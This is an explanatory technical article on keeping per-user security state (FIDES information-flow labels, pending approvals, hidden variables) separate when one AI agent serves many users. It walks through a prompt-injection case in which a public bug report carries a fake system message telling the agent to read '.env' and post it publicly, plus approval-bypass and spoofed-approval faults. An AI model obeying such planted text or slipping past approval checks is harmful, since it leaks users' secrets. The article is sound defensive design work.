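# Keeping security state separate when one AI agent serves many users at once

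## What security state does an agent keep, and why would users share it?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions toward a goal and ordinary software carries them out. A company usually builds an agent once and lets many people use it at the same time. As it works, the agent keeps records that determine what it may do, such as how far to trust a document it has read, which actions still need a person's consent, and which password to use for the file server. Most of these records concern one user or one conversation. If the agent keeps them in a place that all its users share, a record from one person's conversation can determine what happens in another's.

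### The parts of an agent service

The model only produces text. It works inside a loop that *Planarian* (2026), a paper on managing agents' state, calls the agent harness. The harness sends the model its context, checks the output for tool requests, runs the requested tool, and adds the result to the context for the next model call. *Tools* are functions that reach outside the conversation, for instance to read a file or send an email. Some run on the same machine as the harness, which reaches others on remote servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface for such calls.

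Developers usually set this up in an *agent object*, which holds the agent's instructions, tools and middleware. *Middleware* is code that wraps a step to log, change or stop it, and it often includes security checks. In Agent Framework, Microsoft's open-source toolkit for building agents in Python and .NET, middleware can wrap a whole request, a single tool call or a call to the model, according to Microsoft's *Agent Middleware*.

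A *session* is one continuing conversation between an agent and, normally, one user. A *run* is one request within a session, from the user's message to the agent's answer, including all the tool calls in between. In Python, Microsoft's session object has three fields: a local identifier, a dictionary that other components may write to, and an identifier for the provider's copy of the conversation, used when the model provider keeps the record (*service-side history*). The *principal* is the authenticated person or service on whose behalf a request is made, and one principal may have several sessions open. A *tenant* is a customer organisation whose data must stay separate from other organisations' data on the same system.

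*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) formalizes this arrangement as a set of users, one shared agent, a private session for each user, and private context that others see only when its owner shares it. The strict version of that privacy is *noninterference*, which means that nothing one user does changes what another user can observe or do.

### What each kind of state decides

Suppose Alice and Bob work at the same company and share one assistant. It can read private files, read public issues (bug reports that anyone may file on the code-hosting site GitHub), post public comments and write files. These four tools come from an example in Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), in which a stranger files an ordinary-looking bug report that ends with a fake system message. The message tells the agent to read `.env`, a file that often holds passwords,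 and post its contents as a comment. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a demonstration of this threat, in which a public issue caused a coding assistant to publish data from a private repository.

Alice asks the assistant to deal with this issue. Meanwhile Bob asks it to summarise a file and post a harmless comment elsewhere. Whether each action goes ahead depends on the *security state*, which is everything the software consults to decide if an action is allowed:

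- *Information-flow labels* mark data with how far its source is trusted and who may see it. The issue is untrusted and public. The `.env` file is trusted and private.
- The *context label* combines the labels of everything the agent has read so far in a session. It decides which *sinks* the agent may use, a sink being a tool through which data leaves or something changes. Once Alice's session contains the issue, the software refuses to write files. Once it contains `.env` as well, the software also refuses to post public comments.
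- A *pending approval* is a stored tool call that waits for a human to allow or refuse it. Agent Framework can turn a blocked call into one. Without some such arrangement there is no question to answer, since Microsoft's safety guidance warns that tools run without approval by default.
- A *standing grant* is a permission that stays in force after the call for which the user gave it, such as "allow for this session". It decides which questions the software stops asking. AgentScope, a Java framework for agents, keeps a session's permissions even after the user clears the conversation.
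- Hidden content is untrusted text that the software keeps away from the main model. By default, Agent Framework's label system puts such text in a separate store and shows the model only a reference such as `var_abc123`. The store decides which text that reference opens.
- Credentials decide what an outside service lets a tool do, whatever the labels say.

Whether Bob can post a comment should depend only on what his session has read. If the context label is stored in the shared agent object, Alice's session reading a `.env` file blocks Bob's comment, which is a nuisance. Storing a standing grant there is worse, because Alice's "allow" can let through an action that Bob never saw.

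### How long each piece of state should live

A *scope key* is the identifier that software uses to store and look up a piece of state. A plain field in an agent object has no explicit key, so everyone who uses the object gets the same value. Where a developer stores a value therefore determines both how long it lasts and who shares it.

The widest of the five usual places is the *process*, the running server program with its own memory. In Microsoft's hosting guide, for instance, developers register the client that connects to the model as a "singleton", one object for the whole program. The narrowest place is a single tool call.

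| Lifetime | State that belongs there | If it lives too long | If it lives too short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | The client that connects to the model provider | It goes on using a key that the operator has replaced | The server reconnects for every request |
| Agent object | Instructions, tool list, fixed policy rules | Users keep working under old rules after the developer has tightened them | The server repeats start-up work for every request |
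| Session | Context label, standing grants | Bob's request runs under Alice's grant, or her label blocks his comment | Untrusted text stays in the history without its label, so the agent may write files again |
| Run | The user and tenant behind the request | A tool acts for Bob in Alice's name | A late tool call finds no user and must refuse or guess |
| Single tool call | A person's consent to one call with particular arguments | The same "yes" covers a second, different comment | The "yes" disappears before the tool starts, and the user must answer again |

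The context label has to last as long as the text it covers stays in the conversation history, which can be longer than one run. Microsoft's article describes the label as covering everything the model has read "so far in this run", which makes it easy to confuse a run with a session. When Alice sends a second message, a new run begins, but the malicious issue is still in the history. If the label ended with the first run, the issue would stay in the history without it.

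A cache that is harmless in a code sample can leak data when users share it. A sample in Microsoft's *Agent vs Run Scope* includes middleware that saves answers in a dictionary inside the middleware object, using only the text of the last message as the lookup key. The sample asks about the weather in New York twice and, as intended, gets the saved answer the second time. If Alice and Bob shared an assistant with that same object attached, and Alice and then Bob asked "What is in my notes?", Bob would get Alice's answer. No tool would run for Bob's request, so no check on tool calls could catch the leak.

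State can also be too short-lived. abi-core's *Sessions & Multi-turn* describes an agent that keeps the conversation in its process memory while several copies of the server share the traffic, so the second message may reach a copy that did not receive the first. The same guide warns of the opposite mistake, in which every browser sends the default identifier "web-session" and all users share one context. A related fault, *session identity drift*, occurs when a continuing session's identifier changes and the software loses the state stored under the old one or attaches it to the wrong session.

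How an agent handles missing state matters as much as where the state is stored. In Microsoft's *Runtime Context*, a sample email tool receives the user and tenant with each run. If the tenant is missing, the tool substitutes "default". This keeps the sample short, but in a service with many customers it would put every request without a tenant into one common pool. A tool that *fails closed* instead refuses an action whenever the information needed to judge it is missing or inconsistent.

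### One process, many requests

A server process commonly handles several requests at once in one of two ways. It can use threads, which are separate lines of execution that share the program's memory. The operating system can switch between threads at almost any moment. Alternatively, the process can run many jobs on one thread and have them take turns. Python's *A Conceptual Overview of asyncio* describes how an *event loop* manages these turns. The loop holds a collection of jobs, gives control to one, and picks another when that job pauses or finishes. In the code, `await` marks the places where a job may pause.

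Real Python's *Async IO in Python* compares async IO to the chess grandmaster Judit Polgár playing 24 opponents. She makes one move at a board and walks to the next while that opponent thinks, so the exhibition takes one hour instead of twelve. She can do this because each board holds the position of its own game. An agent object that stores "the current user" in a single field is more like one board used for all 24 games, because all its users share that field.

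An agent's long pauses come from waiting for the model. *Held While Waiting* (2026) measured 1,094 model calls from deployed agents and found a median wait of 2.74 seconds. The median session in the same data had nine steps, each with its own wait, so a typical session spends about 25 seconds idle. It makes sense for the server to use that time for other users.

Suppose Alice's request sets `current_user` to Alice in the shared agent object and then waits for the model. Bob's request starts, sets the same field to Bob, and waits too. The model replies to Alice's request with a call to open a file. The file tool looks up `current_user`, finds Bob, and opens Bob's file in Alice's conversation, even though each request followed its own instructions correctly.

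A lock that admits one request at a time would prevent this mix-up but make users wait in a queue. It would not remove state left over from earlier runs. If Alice's grant remains in the object after her run, Bob inherits it even if his run starts an hour later.

Tests can easily miss problems that occur only when users' runs overlap. According to Python's guide, `await` does not always return control to the event loop; the awaited code has to wait for something. If a developer tests with a stand-in for the model that answers instantly, Alice's run may finish before Bob's begins in every test.

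*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) traces this problem to timesharing computers, where several programs first had to share resources. The paper found no deliberate isolation even between one tool's work and the next in the agents it examined. It argues that separating users would require giving each user a separate session cache and tool workspace.

### Why developers share the object anyway

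The first reason to share an agent is to avoid repeating its start-up work. In *Multiple sessions with same agent*, on the forum of the Python agent framework Agno, rvm_1 asked whether every session needs its own agent object, since it "seems inefficient to load same tools, files and data" each time. An agent object may also hold open connections to tool servers, which a new object would have to reopen. Sharing also simplifies the code, because developers can create the agent when the server starts and call it from anywhere. Pydantic, whose agent framework is also in Python, recommends creating one agent and using it throughout an application. The BESSER Agentic Framework's *Sessions* page assumes a single agent instance and introduces session objects for that reason.

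An Agno maintainer told rvm_1 that creating a new agent object is "very light-weight" and should add little overhead, so there is probably little to save by sharing one. Giving each session a separate machine can take far more resources. AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents* describes an Amazon cloud service that gives each user session its own small virtual machine and destroys it afterwards. In a simulation in *Held While Waiting*, about 1,000 concurrent sessions held 1,008 isolated environments on average, when a few shared ones would have been enough. The average rose to 28,432 when nobody closed finished sessions and the platform waited 15 minutes to reclaim them. A developer can avoid using separate machines and still create a new agent object for each request.

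Many do not. In the same Agno discussion, another user described writing each visitor's session identifier into a field of one shared agent before running it, which is the same mistake as `current_user`. The maintainer called this "ok" but suggested a new object instead. In *On statelessness of Agno*, chroteus asked directly whether simultaneous requests could influence each other and got a franker answer. The agent would mostly behave correctly, but "race conditions and messy state" were possible. The maintainer promised a new major version that would remove state from the agent, and meanwhile proposed a function that builds a new agent on each call.

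A developer who posts as VanQuy24 reported the problem in discussion 2814 of the GitHub repository for Microsoft's framework. The application used a WorkflowAgent, an object that presents a multi-step workflow as a single agent. All users shared one instance, and some steps paused for a person's input. Conversations appeared to "overwrite or leak into each other", especially when workflows ran at the same time. VanQuy24 asked where context, history and saved progress should be stored.

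The one reply offered code that saves each conversation's checkpoints, snapshots from which a workflow can resume, in a folder of its own. This covers perhaps half the problem. It lets a user come back days later and find the right pending question. But the code still draws every agent from a single workflow object, so the live state stays shared while the saved state is separate. (It also names its key `user_id` and fills it with the conversation's identifier, which is a reminder to check what a scope key really contains.)

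In its documentation on workflow state, Microsoft advises against reusing one workflow instance for several requests. New workflows still share their steps' internal state if the developer creates the steps beforehand and passes the same ones to each workflow. Microsoft therefore recommends creating the steps, agents and workflow together inside one function and calling it for every request. Where creating them takes a lot of resources, the .NET version allows shared steps that clear their state between runs. Wullems (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework*, learned from an error message that the .NET version also prevents a second runner from using a workflow that already belongs to another.

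AgentScope has changed its design for sharing agents more than once. An early guide, AgentScope's *Key Concepts*, says that agents hold their own conversation history and that nobody may call the same instance concurrently. Version 2 reversed this with what AgentScope calls a "stateless agent engine", in which the instance holds only fixed configuration and the framework looks up everything else by user and session, so one instance can serve all users. But the object kept a method for reading "the agent's state". When several calls were in progress, this method returned the state of the most recently active session, so middleware that used it to check one user's permissions could have read another's.

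In AgentScope's later documentation, that method returns a fixed default session. The documentation also now advises developers to share the configuration but build a separate agent for each request, though it notes that sharing an instance "is also supported". With separate agents, Alice and Bob each get their own agent object, but both objects still use the same tools and middleware, which must not store the current user in their own fields.

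## How do information-flow labels leak from one session to another?

Middleware that checks labels has to keep a record of what the agent has read, so sharing it is risky even between separate agent objects. The best-documented example is FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System), the label system behind Alice and Bob's assistant. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes FIDES as designed around a single user's request. Microsoft added it to the Python version of Agent Framework in May 2026 as an experimental feature. If two sessions share its context label, FIDES can block a harmless action or leak private data.

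### How FIDES decides whether a tool may run

A FIDES label has two parts. Integrity is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and confidentiality is either public (L, for "low") or secret (H, for "high"). Costa and colleagues put the values in order, T ⊑ U and L ⊑ H, with the more restrictive value on the right. To combine two labels, the software takes the more restrictive value of each part. This operation is the *join*, with the symbol ⊔. For the malicious issue and the `.env` file, this gives:

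(U, L) ⊔ (T, H) = (U, H)

Microsoft's version uses the word "private" for the secret level and adds a third level above it, `user_identity`, for credentials and personal details.

The context label normally starts as trusted and public. Whenever a message enters the history, the software joins the message's label to the context label. A join can make the context label more restrictive but never less. In its launch article, Microsoft warns that one untrusted issue makes the rest of the run untrusted unless the developer explicitly drops it.

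Each sink has limits on the data it accepts, and the software checks the context label against those limits before the tool runs. The `write_file` tool is set to `accepts_untrusted=False`, and `post_comment` caps confidentiality at public. A malicious issue may trick the model into calling either tool, but the software blocks any call that violates these limits, regardless of the model's output.

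Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark that includes attacks on agents with tools. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every prompt injection attack in the benchmark. With the policy checks off, practical attacks succeeded against every design they compared, including FIDES. The checks depend on labels, so a check that uses the wrong person's label may be no better than no check.

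Missing labels can also weaken the check. The launch article says that a tool without a label counts as trusted and public. Microsoft's documentation says that unlabelled tool output defaults to untrusted and public, and describes this as failing closed. But this default fails closed only for integrity. If a developer forgets to label a tool that reads private files, its output still counts as public, and `post_comment` will accept it.

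Because the context label rises so easily, it can soon block useful work. FIDES eases this by hiding a tool result behind a reference, such as `var_abc123`, whenever the result would raise the context label. Costa and colleagues call these references variables. The model can pass a variable's name to another tool, and the software substitutes the real content, with its original label, when it prepares the call. A trusted request can then send a message with untrusted text if the tool's policy permits it.

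When the agent needs to know what the hidden text says, it can query a *quarantined model*, a second model that has no tools and sees only a prompt and the chosen variables. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces this arrangement to Simon Willison's "Dual LLM pattern" of 2023. An instruction in the hidden text may still manipulate the quarantined model, but the model can only produce more text, which the software labels untrusted too. Costa and colleagues can also restrict the answer to a fixed form. A yes-or-no answer, for example, can carry at most one bit from the untrusted text.

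### The formal model has one user

Costa and colleagues describe the planner, the part that decides the next step, as a function that takes a state σ and the latest message and returns a new state and an action. In FIDES, σ holds the conversation history, the context label and the hidden variables. The loop starts with one user's query and passes each new σ to the next step.

This model represents other people only in labels, as a document's permitted readers or possible writers. It has only one conversation, so the paper's security guarantee does not cover a program that confuses one conversation's σ with another's. Tools can read and write a "global datastore", but only the tools in this one loop change it, so it does not capture changes made by other people.

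A real program has to store σ between steps. In Agent Framework, developers attach a `SecureAgentConfig` object to the agent, which adds the label-tracking and policy-checking middleware. Microsoft says agent-level middleware applies to every run. If that middleware keeps the context label in an ordinary field, all sessions that use the middleware share one label.

The framework also offers session state as a better place to store the label. In its list of significant Python changes, Microsoft (2026) says that tools and function middleware can now access session state through the invocation context, an object they receive with each call. Middleware can use it to find the label of the session that made the call. Both timelines below assume that the developer used a shared field instead.

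### Alice's private file blocks Bob

| Step | Alice's session | Bob's session | Shared label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starts | | trusted, public |
| 2 | Reads `.env` | | trusted, private |
| 3 | Waits for the model | Starts | trusted, private |
| 4 | Still waits | Tries to post a harmless comment | trusted, private |
| 5 | Still waits | The software refuses | trusted, private |

Bob has read nothing private, so he can infer from the refusal that someone else has. With `approval_on_violation=True`, he learns more, because the approval prompt shows the tool and the label that caused the block. He could also try a harmless comment every minute and learn roughly when a colleague opened a private file. He gets very little information this way, because the label has only six possible values and never falls, but he shouldn't get any.

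Outsiders can also affect the integrity half of the label, because anyone can file a public issue. If Alice's session reads one, the shared label becomes untrusted, and the assistant refuses to write files for any user until somebody clears the label or restarts the server. This happens even if the issue contains no hidden instructions.

If the agent asks for approval instead of refusing, users will probably get used to the prompts. Bob knows his comment is harmless, so he approves it, and he will be quicker to approve the next one. Costa and colleagues mention this "confirmation fatigue" as a weakness of relying on human approval.

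### Bob's new session exposes Alice's file

An operator whose users keep getting these refusals will look for a way to clear the label. Clearing it at the start of a new session seems natural, since the session has read nothing yet.

| Step | Alice's session | Bob's session | Shared label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the malicious issue | | untrusted, public |
| 2 | Reads `.env` | | untrusted, private |
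| 3 | Waits for the model | Starts, and the software resets the label | trusted, public |
| 4 | The model asks to post the contents of `.env` | Waits for the model | trusted, public |
| 5 | The check passes and the tool posts the secret | Still waits | trusted, public |

Bob did nothing wrong, and the software applied the policy as written, but it checked Alice's `post_comment` request against the label for Bob's empty conversation. The reset had also erased "untrusted", so an attack on file writing would have worked too.

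If new sessions start at random, on average once every ten seconds, the chance that at least one starts during a median model call of 2.74 seconds is 1 − e^(−0.274), or about 24%. With one new session a minute, it is about 4.5%. These figures cover only the wait between reading the file and posting the comment. If Alice reads `.env` in one run and the model tries to post it in her next, the period of risk also includes the time she spends typing. A lock on runs would not prevent a leak in that case, because Bob's session could start and finish between her two runs.

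Agno, the framework whose maintainer promised to take state out of the agent in a new major version, has had a related fault. Wiz's *CVE-2025-64168*, disclosed in October 2025, describes a race condition, a fault whose outcome depends on the timing of overlapping work, in Agno versions 2.0.0 to 2.2.2. It could occur under high concurrency when a caller passed `session_state` to a run. The entry also classifies the fault as an exposure of a resource "to Wrong Sphere". The fault scores 7.1 out of 10 for severity and is rated hard to exploit. The entry concerns session data in general and does not mention labels, but labels kept in such data would be exposed to the same kind of fault.

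### Bob's run reads Alice's hidden content

Hidden content has to be stored somewhere, and sessions can share that store too. Suppose the agent reads a customer's email in Alice's session, and the software saves it as `var_abc123`. In Bob's session, the agent then asks the quarantined model to summarise `var_abc123`. Bob might have copied the name from a log, or his model might have read it in a malicious document. If the store looks up content by name alone, Bob gets a summary of Alice's email.

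The policy check does not prevent this. Agent Framework automatically allows its own security tools, `quarantined_llm` and `inspect_variable`, to run in an untrusted context. The email may keep its "private" label, which would stop Bob's assistant from posting the summary in public, but Bob can still read it in his own chat. Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as harmless by default and check policies only before tool calls. This makes sense with one user, who is presumably allowed to see their own data. With two users, the reply can leak one user's data to the other, and the label "private" does not record whose data it is. Labels could instead list who may read the data, but the software would then have to check replies as well.

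Predictable variable names make leaks between sessions more likely. In their examples, Costa and colleagues build these names from the tool's name and a running number, such as `#read_emails_0`. The names are unambiguous within one planner's memory, but in a shared store where each session counts from zero, Alice's first batch of emails and Bob's would have the same name, and the later one would overwrite the earlier. If Alice's batch was stored later, Bob could retrieve her emails under the name he already uses for his own, without having to guess it.

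A long random name prevents collisions and makes guessing impractical, but anyone who learns the name can still use it, so the store also needs to check which session owns the content. Version 1.26.0 of Microsoft's Agent Framework, from November 2026, added a fix to "authenticate session-owned hidden placeholders", according to Microsoft's release notes as reproduced in Releasebot's *Agent Framework Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

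### What the reviewers of FIDES found

Reviewers found some of these risks before the release, in April and May 2026, when they examined the pull request (the proposed code change) that added FIDES to Agent Framework. They identified three kinds of shared state: a context stored in a module-global variable, which the whole program shares; a quarantine client, the object that connects to the quarantined model, which a second agent could overwrite; and thread-local storage that concurrent tasks on one thread would share. They also raised problems with approvals.

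The design of the security tools explains why someone would use a global variable here. A documented call to `quarantined_llm` contains a prompt and a list of variable names, but not the store that holds those variables or the client for the quarantined model, so the function has to get both from somewhere else. A global variable is the simplest place to keep them, and it works in a sample with one agent and one user.

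An overwritten quarantine client can leak data even without a race condition. Suppose a server creates a personnel department agent whose quarantined model runs in a restricted account, then creates a public website agent with a different client. If both configurations set the same global variable, the personnel agent sends its hidden documents to the website's account from then on. The context label cannot prevent this because the transfer happens inside a tool that the framework always allows.

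This fault remained after the review. Microsoft announced FIDES on 20 May 2026, but only version 1.24.0, released on 30 October, "scope[d] FIDES quarantine clients to their owning configuration", according to Releasebot's copy of the entry. All the sessions of one agent can still share a client, which is reasonable because the client need not hold any one user's data.

The fixes for the global context and the thread-local storage are harder to date. Version 1.22.0, from 15 October, isolated "standalone FIDES session state", according to an entry for two user-interface packages. This may have fixed a related fault, but the entry is a single phrase, with no explanation of what sessions had been sharing. Later versions tightened FIDES further. Version 1.25.0, for instance, puts hidden values into a tool call only after the policy check has approved the call. Such changes are normal for an experimental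 feature, but anyone who adopted FIDES at launch can't assume that the May version kept sessions apart.

### Thread-local storage and context variables

Thread-local storage gives each thread its own copy of a value. If a server handles Alice's request on one thread and Bob's on another, each request has its own label. But an event loop can run both requests as tasks on the same thread, and thread-local storage then gives both the same value, just as a global variable would. Labels can also leak on a server with many threads, because servers usually reuse threads and Bob's request may read a label left by Alice's.

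Python's *context variables* solve the event-loop problem. Each asyncio task receives a copy of the current context when it starts, so setting a variable in Alice's task does not change it in Bob's. The copy is shallow, however. It copies the reference to an object and leaves the object itself in place. The following code shows the difference:

```python
label = ContextVar("label", default={"confidentiality": "public"})

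# Changes the one dictionary that every task sees by default
label.get()["confidentiality"] = "private"

# Changes the value for the current task only
label.set({"confidentiality": "private"})
```

If Alice's task runs the first of these changes, Bob's task reads "private" too. The two tasks have separate variables that point to the same dictionary, so state leaks between them even though the developer chose the right kind of storage.

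Using a fresh value for every change can lose updates made in child tasks. A model can request two tools at once, and a framework may run each in its own child task. If one tool reads `.env` and its task sets a new label, the change doesn't reach the parent, which continues with the old, public label. Putting a mutable object in the context variable avoids this, because parent and child then share the same updates. The software must create a separate object for each session before starting any child tasks, and it must join the labels from concurrent updates so that neither overwrites the other.

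Threads can also cause problems, because a new thread does not usually inherit context variables. The release notes of Strands Agents, another agent framework, list a change that passes these variables to a background thread used for tool connections. The same release added protection against parallel calls "corrupting agent state".

Even a correct context variable usually lasts for only one request, so the software must save the context label with the session and load it again for that session's next request.

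### When the software forgets the label

One FIDES sample had the opposite fault. It called the agent without passing a session, so the software lost the context label between turns. This is harmless if the application also drops the old messages, but if it resends them, the malicious issue returns without its label.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) discusses whether SEAGENT, a system for controlling what agents may do, should keep its information-flow graph between requests. The graph records how information moves between users, agents, tools and databases, and SEAGENT compares it with security policies before a tool runs. Keeping the graph from one request to the next causes false alarms, because a web search in one request can make an unrelated request for a photo look like an attack. Clearing the graph but keeping the conversation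 is dangerous, because a search result might contain the instruction "grant location access on next request", and by the next request the graph would no longer show where that instruction came from.

SEAGENT clears both after each request. A separate model then selects the earlier messages that the new request needs, and the software restores them to the conversation along with their origin in the graph. This keeps the text and its history together, but it relies on a model to pick the right messages. Agent Framework took a simpler step in version 1.26.0 by classifying replayed messages "conservatively" if they lack the framework's stamp.

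### What it would mean to keep two users apart

Noninterference gives a way to state what went wrong in all these cases. Let *w* be everything Alice and Bob do, in order. Let *w* − A be the same sequence without Alice's actions, and let out_B(*w*) be everything Bob observes. The system satisfies noninterference between the two if, for every possible *w*:

out_B(*w*) = out_B(*w* − A)  and  out_A(*w*) = out_A(*w* − B)

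The left-hand equation fails when Alice's private file blocks Bob's comment, because the comment would have gone through without her actions. It also fails when Bob reads her hidden email. The right-hand equation fails when Bob's new session resets the label and Alice's assistant then posts the secret, which it would have refused to do if Bob had not started a session.

The definition needs adjusting for real agents. A model often gives different answers to the same prompt, so either "equal" has to mean equally likely, or a test has to fix the model's answers in advance. Taken strictly, the definition also forbids Alice's long request from slowing Bob's down. Most shared servers would fail that requirement, so a practical version leaves timing out.

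Even within one session, Costa and colleagues prove only that FIDES satisfies *explicit secrecy*, a weaker property than noninterference. If two versions of the datastore differ only in their secrets, and the agent takes the same sequence of steps in both, the public data must still match afterwards. The property doesn't cover what an observer could infer from which steps the agent took. Costa and colleagues chose it because full noninterference would essentially ban the agent from calling any tool that may write public data once it has called one that may read secrets, which would make many agents useless.

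That objection is much weaker between users. Alice's assistant may need to read a private file and then post a public comment, but Bob's comment rarely needs anything from Alice's conversation. It is therefore reasonable to require explicit secrecy within a session and noninterference between sessions. Extending the paper's guarantee to two users would not be enough, because explicit secrecy would allow Alice's file to block Bob's comment. Bob would then learn something from the refusal, even though no data passed from Alice to him.

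### Does SEAGENT achieve it?

Ji and colleagues claim that SEAGENT guarantees noninterference among users. They were motivated partly by an experiment in a simulated smart home, where an owner and a guest talk to the same assistant. They combined the owner's harmless request and the guest's demand to open the front door in one prompt. The guest's attack remained feasible even against SecAlign, a defence that trains the model to resist such instructions. They conclude that the software has to keep users' contexts separate.

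SEAGENT gives each user *u* five components of their own:

S_u = (C_u, T_u, R_u, G_u, M_u)

Each user has their own conversation context, tool calls, responses, information-flow graph and memory. The argument for noninterference is that a user's context and memory determine that user's tool calls and responses, and the tool calls and memory determine the graph. Since all five belong to one user, another user cannot affect them.

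The weak point is that the context and memory do not fully determine the responses. Tools and databases also affect them, and neither is in the list. In the smart home, for example, a guest leaves a message with one tool and the owner's assistant reads it with another. The owner would see something different if the guest had not left the message, so noninterference fails. No one would want to prevent this, since those tools are meant to pass on messages. SEAGENT's policies can limit what the assistant does after reading the message, which is useful but is a different protection from noninterference.

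The policy database is missing from the list too, and this looks more like a mistake. When SEAGENT prompts the user about a risky action, the user can choose "Always allow this pattern". The software then adds a permanent rule to the database and gives it priority in later decisions. If Alice and Bob share the database, her choice can remove a prompt Bob would otherwise have seen. A rule could in principle apply only to Alice, but the node types that Ji and colleagues describe for rules are agents, tools and databases, not users. Giving each user a separate set of exceptions would solve this.

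Ji and colleagues report that no attack in their benchmarks succeeded against SEAGENT. They list indirect prompt injection, poisoned databases, untrusted agents and agents that trick other agents, but not interference between two users. The claim that SEAGENT prevents such interference therefore rests on the argument about separate components. That argument supports the narrower conclusion that separate components are enough to keep Alice from affecting Bob if the tools, databases and policies behave the same whatever she does, and the model's answers to him depend only on his own context and memory.

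## How can one user's pending approval take effect in another's session?

A context label can stay inside the server, but a call stopped for approval must be shown to a person, who may answer days later. The answer arrives as a new request, so the server has to find the call it belongs to. If Alice's and Bob's calls wait in one shared store, the server may find the wrong call or accept an answer from the wrong person.

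### The life of an approval

Suppose Alice's assistant wants to post the comment "Fixed in version 3" on a bug report, and the developer has set `post_comment` to require approval. Her web page talks to the agent through AG-UI, a protocol for connecting web interfaces to agents. In Agent Framework's version, which Microsoft's *agent-framework-ag-ui 1.8.1* (2026) documents, the approval goes roughly like this:

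1. The software stops the call before the tool runs and stores it on the server.
2. The run ends with an *interrupt*, a message with an identifier such as `approval_1`, the tool's name, its arguments and the form that an answer must take.
3. Alice's browser shows her the call.
4. She answers, and the browser sends a new request with the identifier and her decision.
5. The server looks up the identifier and checks the answer against the stored call.
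6. The tool runs, and the agent continues.

Sometimes the software never stops the call for approval. Version 1.23.0 of the .NET framework, released on 1 October 2026, fixed a bug that let a function tool bypass approval, according to Releasebot. Later that month, Python version 1.24.0 began enforcing a tool's registered approval requirement even when a workflow step omits it or turns it off.

### When sessions share the store

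If the store looks up calls by identifier alone, anyone who sends `approval_1` can answer Alice's approval request. If the server then resumes Alice's session, the tool acts with her permissions even though she never approved the call. If it runs the call in Bob's session instead, the result, which could be a private file, appears in his chat.

Approvals can also get mixed up without an attacker, just as numbered names can mix up hidden content. If every session numbers its approvals from one, Bob's `approval_1`, a call to write a file, can overwrite Alice's `approval_1`. When Alice reads her comment and clicks "Allow", the server writes Bob's file.

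Random identifiers help if they are long enough to stay unique as unanswered approvals accumulate. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers building agents on its cloud, uses a seven-day limit in its examples and describes typical waits of "months or years" for some workflows. With six random hexadecimal digits per identifier, 1,000 waiting approvals would have about a 3% chance of containing a duplicate, and 10,000 would have about a 95% chance. Longer identifiers make the risk of accidental duplicates negligible, but the server still has to check who is using them.

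An approval request can also time out before anyone answers. Cloudflare's timeout-handling example checks for an empty answer and stops if it finds one. Cloudflare's basic example has the same seven-day limit but processes an expense without that check. If a timeout produces an empty answer, as the first example assumes, the basic example would process the expense after seven days even though nobody had approved it.

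### When the browser supplies the details

A person can only consent to what the screen shows. Cloudflare's sample approval list shows an amount for each expense, but the code that fills the list sets every amount to 0, with a comment that the real value would come from the workflow. If a developer copied this code unchanged, the application would ask a manager to approve $0 and then pay the full amount.

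An approval response is easier to falsify than the approval request, because it comes from the user's machine. In .NET, the class defined in *ToolApprovalResponseContent.cs* holds the request's identifier, the decision and the tool call. If that object has passed through a browser, the call inside it may have changed, so the server should run its own stored copy of the call.

Until June 2026, the Python AG-UI package stored only the function's name for each pending approval. A browser could show Alice one comment and return an approval for a different one, and the names would still match. moonbox3's *Match AG-UI approval responses to requested arguments* (2026), which Microsoft merged on 8 June, added the arguments to the stored record. The package puts the arguments in a standard form before comparing them, so harmless differences such as field order do not cause a mismatch. If the arguments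 differ, it ignores the answer and keeps the call pending, so the real answer can still be accepted.

The November version of the package also lets people edit a call. An answer can include `editedArgs`, which replaces all the arguments, so Alice can correct a typo before the comment is posted. This makes the ownership check more important, because without it someone who redeems Alice's identifier could post any comment in her name. Microsoft sends approved calls back through the agent's normal run, where middleware can check the edited version too.

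A real service should also take the approver's name from the authenticated request. In Cloudflare's sample, the web page calls `approve` with the workflow's identifier and the text "admin", and the server records that text as the approver. Another sample requires several approvers and rejects a second approval from the same `userId`, but the caller supplies the `userId`, so one person could approve twice by using two different IDs.

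### When the server runs a different call

A user's genuine approval can run the wrong call if the server stores the call's details separately from the approval. This could happen in Agent Framework's declarative workflows, which developers write as configuration files. The software stored a waiting call's details under the workflow step's key. If the same step paused twice, the second call's details could replace the first's, and approving the first prompt could then run the second call.

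peibekwe's *Additional bug fix for declarative workflows* (2026), merged on 12 June, removed that separate record. The resumed step now takes its details from the original request, which the framework returns together with the answer. An automated reviewer described the fault as "approve X then call Y". The change also added the name of the tool server connection to the sample's approval prompt, since tools on two servers can have the same name.

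Another automated reviewer noticed that the first draft still read the result's destination from workflow state that could change while the call awaited approval. Alice might approve reading a file for her own conversation, and the text could end up in a different one. A later automated review of the pull request raised no objections. This is a good reason to treat the destination of a tool's output as part of the call the person approves.

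The reviewers of FIDES found two related problems in its approval code. First, the software marked a tool result as pending with a "magic" text string. A web page or bug report could contain the same string, and the software could not reliably tell it from a real marker. Second, the software rebuilt an approval's security metadata from what the client sent. This metadata can include the label that caused the block, so a false answer could change the stated reason for the approval as well as the decision. Both problems are solved if the server keeps the status and metadata in its own fields and the client sends back only an identifier and an answer.

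### Pull request 6594

None of these June changes checks who is answering. Pull request 6594, eavanvalkenburg's *Extend hosted session scoping to approval handling* (2026), proposed such a check for Foundry Hosting, the package that runs Agent Framework agents on Microsoft's cloud platform. When the server stores an approval, it also stores an *isolation key* derived from the identity of the hosted session. When an answer arrives, the server derives the key again and releases the call only if the two keys match exactly.

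Two users can end up with the same key if the software joins its parts unsafely. If it put a colon between the user and the session, user `a:b` in session `c` and user `a` in session `b:c` would both get the key `a:b:c`, and each could redeem the other's approvals. The proposed code prevents this by encoding the parts as JSON, a text format that marks where each value begins and ends. As JSON lists, the two keys would be `["a:b","c"]` and `["a","b:c"]`.

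Approvals that the server saved to files before the change have no key. The new code rejects them because otherwise anyone could redeem them. As a result, some people would have to answer a prompt again.

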